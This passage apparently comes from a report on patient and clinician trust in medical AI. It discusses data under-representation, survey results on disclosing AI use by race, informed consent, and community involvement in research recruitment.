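Under-representation can make a system less accurate, although the size of the effect varies widely. There is no direct evidence in medical AI that poor accuracy leads back to distrust. The drug experiment suggests that patients become doubtful when they learn that a trial included few people like them, but someone has to tell them.

### Clinicians' trust

Patients often rely on a clinician's opinion of a system they cannot judge themselves. In the experiment by Robertson and colleagues, the odds of choosing AI were 1.25 times as high when the patient's own doctor presented it as the usual choice. A doctor who trusts a biased system too much can therefore lead patients to trust it too.

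Clinicians do not always raise bias as a concern. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 professionals about AI for patients with several long-term conditions. Fourteen worried about inaccuracy and 12 about patients who struggle with technology, but only one mentioned bias in the data. The study also cites Canadian discussions between clinicians and patients in which bias came up every time, possibly because patients were present.

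Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues showed doctors profiles of invented diabetes drugs. Doctors were more willing to prescribe a drug when its trial had included more Black patients, and this mattered about half as much as the drug's effectiveness. The effect was close to zero among doctors who did not routinely treat Black patients. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI systems, but it suggests that reporting their results by subgroup would matter most to doctors who routinely treat patients from those subgroups.

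### Disclosure, consent and community involvement

In Pew's 2026 survey, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them about AI in their care. The share was 75% among White adults, 67% among Black adults and 66% among Hispanic adults. The gap was wider for diagnosis, where 86% of White adults and 64% of Black adults wanted to know if AI was involved. Overall, 63% wanted more say over the use of AI, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

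These answers show that patients want disclosure, but not that it would raise their trust or improve their care. In the rash experiment, disclosing that the data were representative attracted patients, but disclosing that they were skewed did not deter them. A hospital that mentioned only its data's good points would gain trust even if the data also had flaws. A more useful notice would give the system's sensitivity for the patient's group and the number of cases used to measure it, or say that nobody has measured it.

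In *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, Jackson (2026) calls for specific guidelines on informed consent. Consent gives patients little control if refusing the AI means going without the test, as it might at a clinic with no specialist nearby.

HIV research is the best example of community involvement. Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues compared HIV trials, in which Black patients are well represented, with cancer trials, in which they are not. Both fields have large research networks and substantial US government funding, but HIV researchers worked with affected communities from the study design stage onwards and placed trial sites in and around hospitals that serve poorer patients. The comparison cannot separate the effect of community involvement from that of easier access, and the two diseases differ in other ways. A hospital network collecting data for an AI system could make access easier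 by recruiting through its rural clinics, and could involve patients there by asking what would make them willing to take part.
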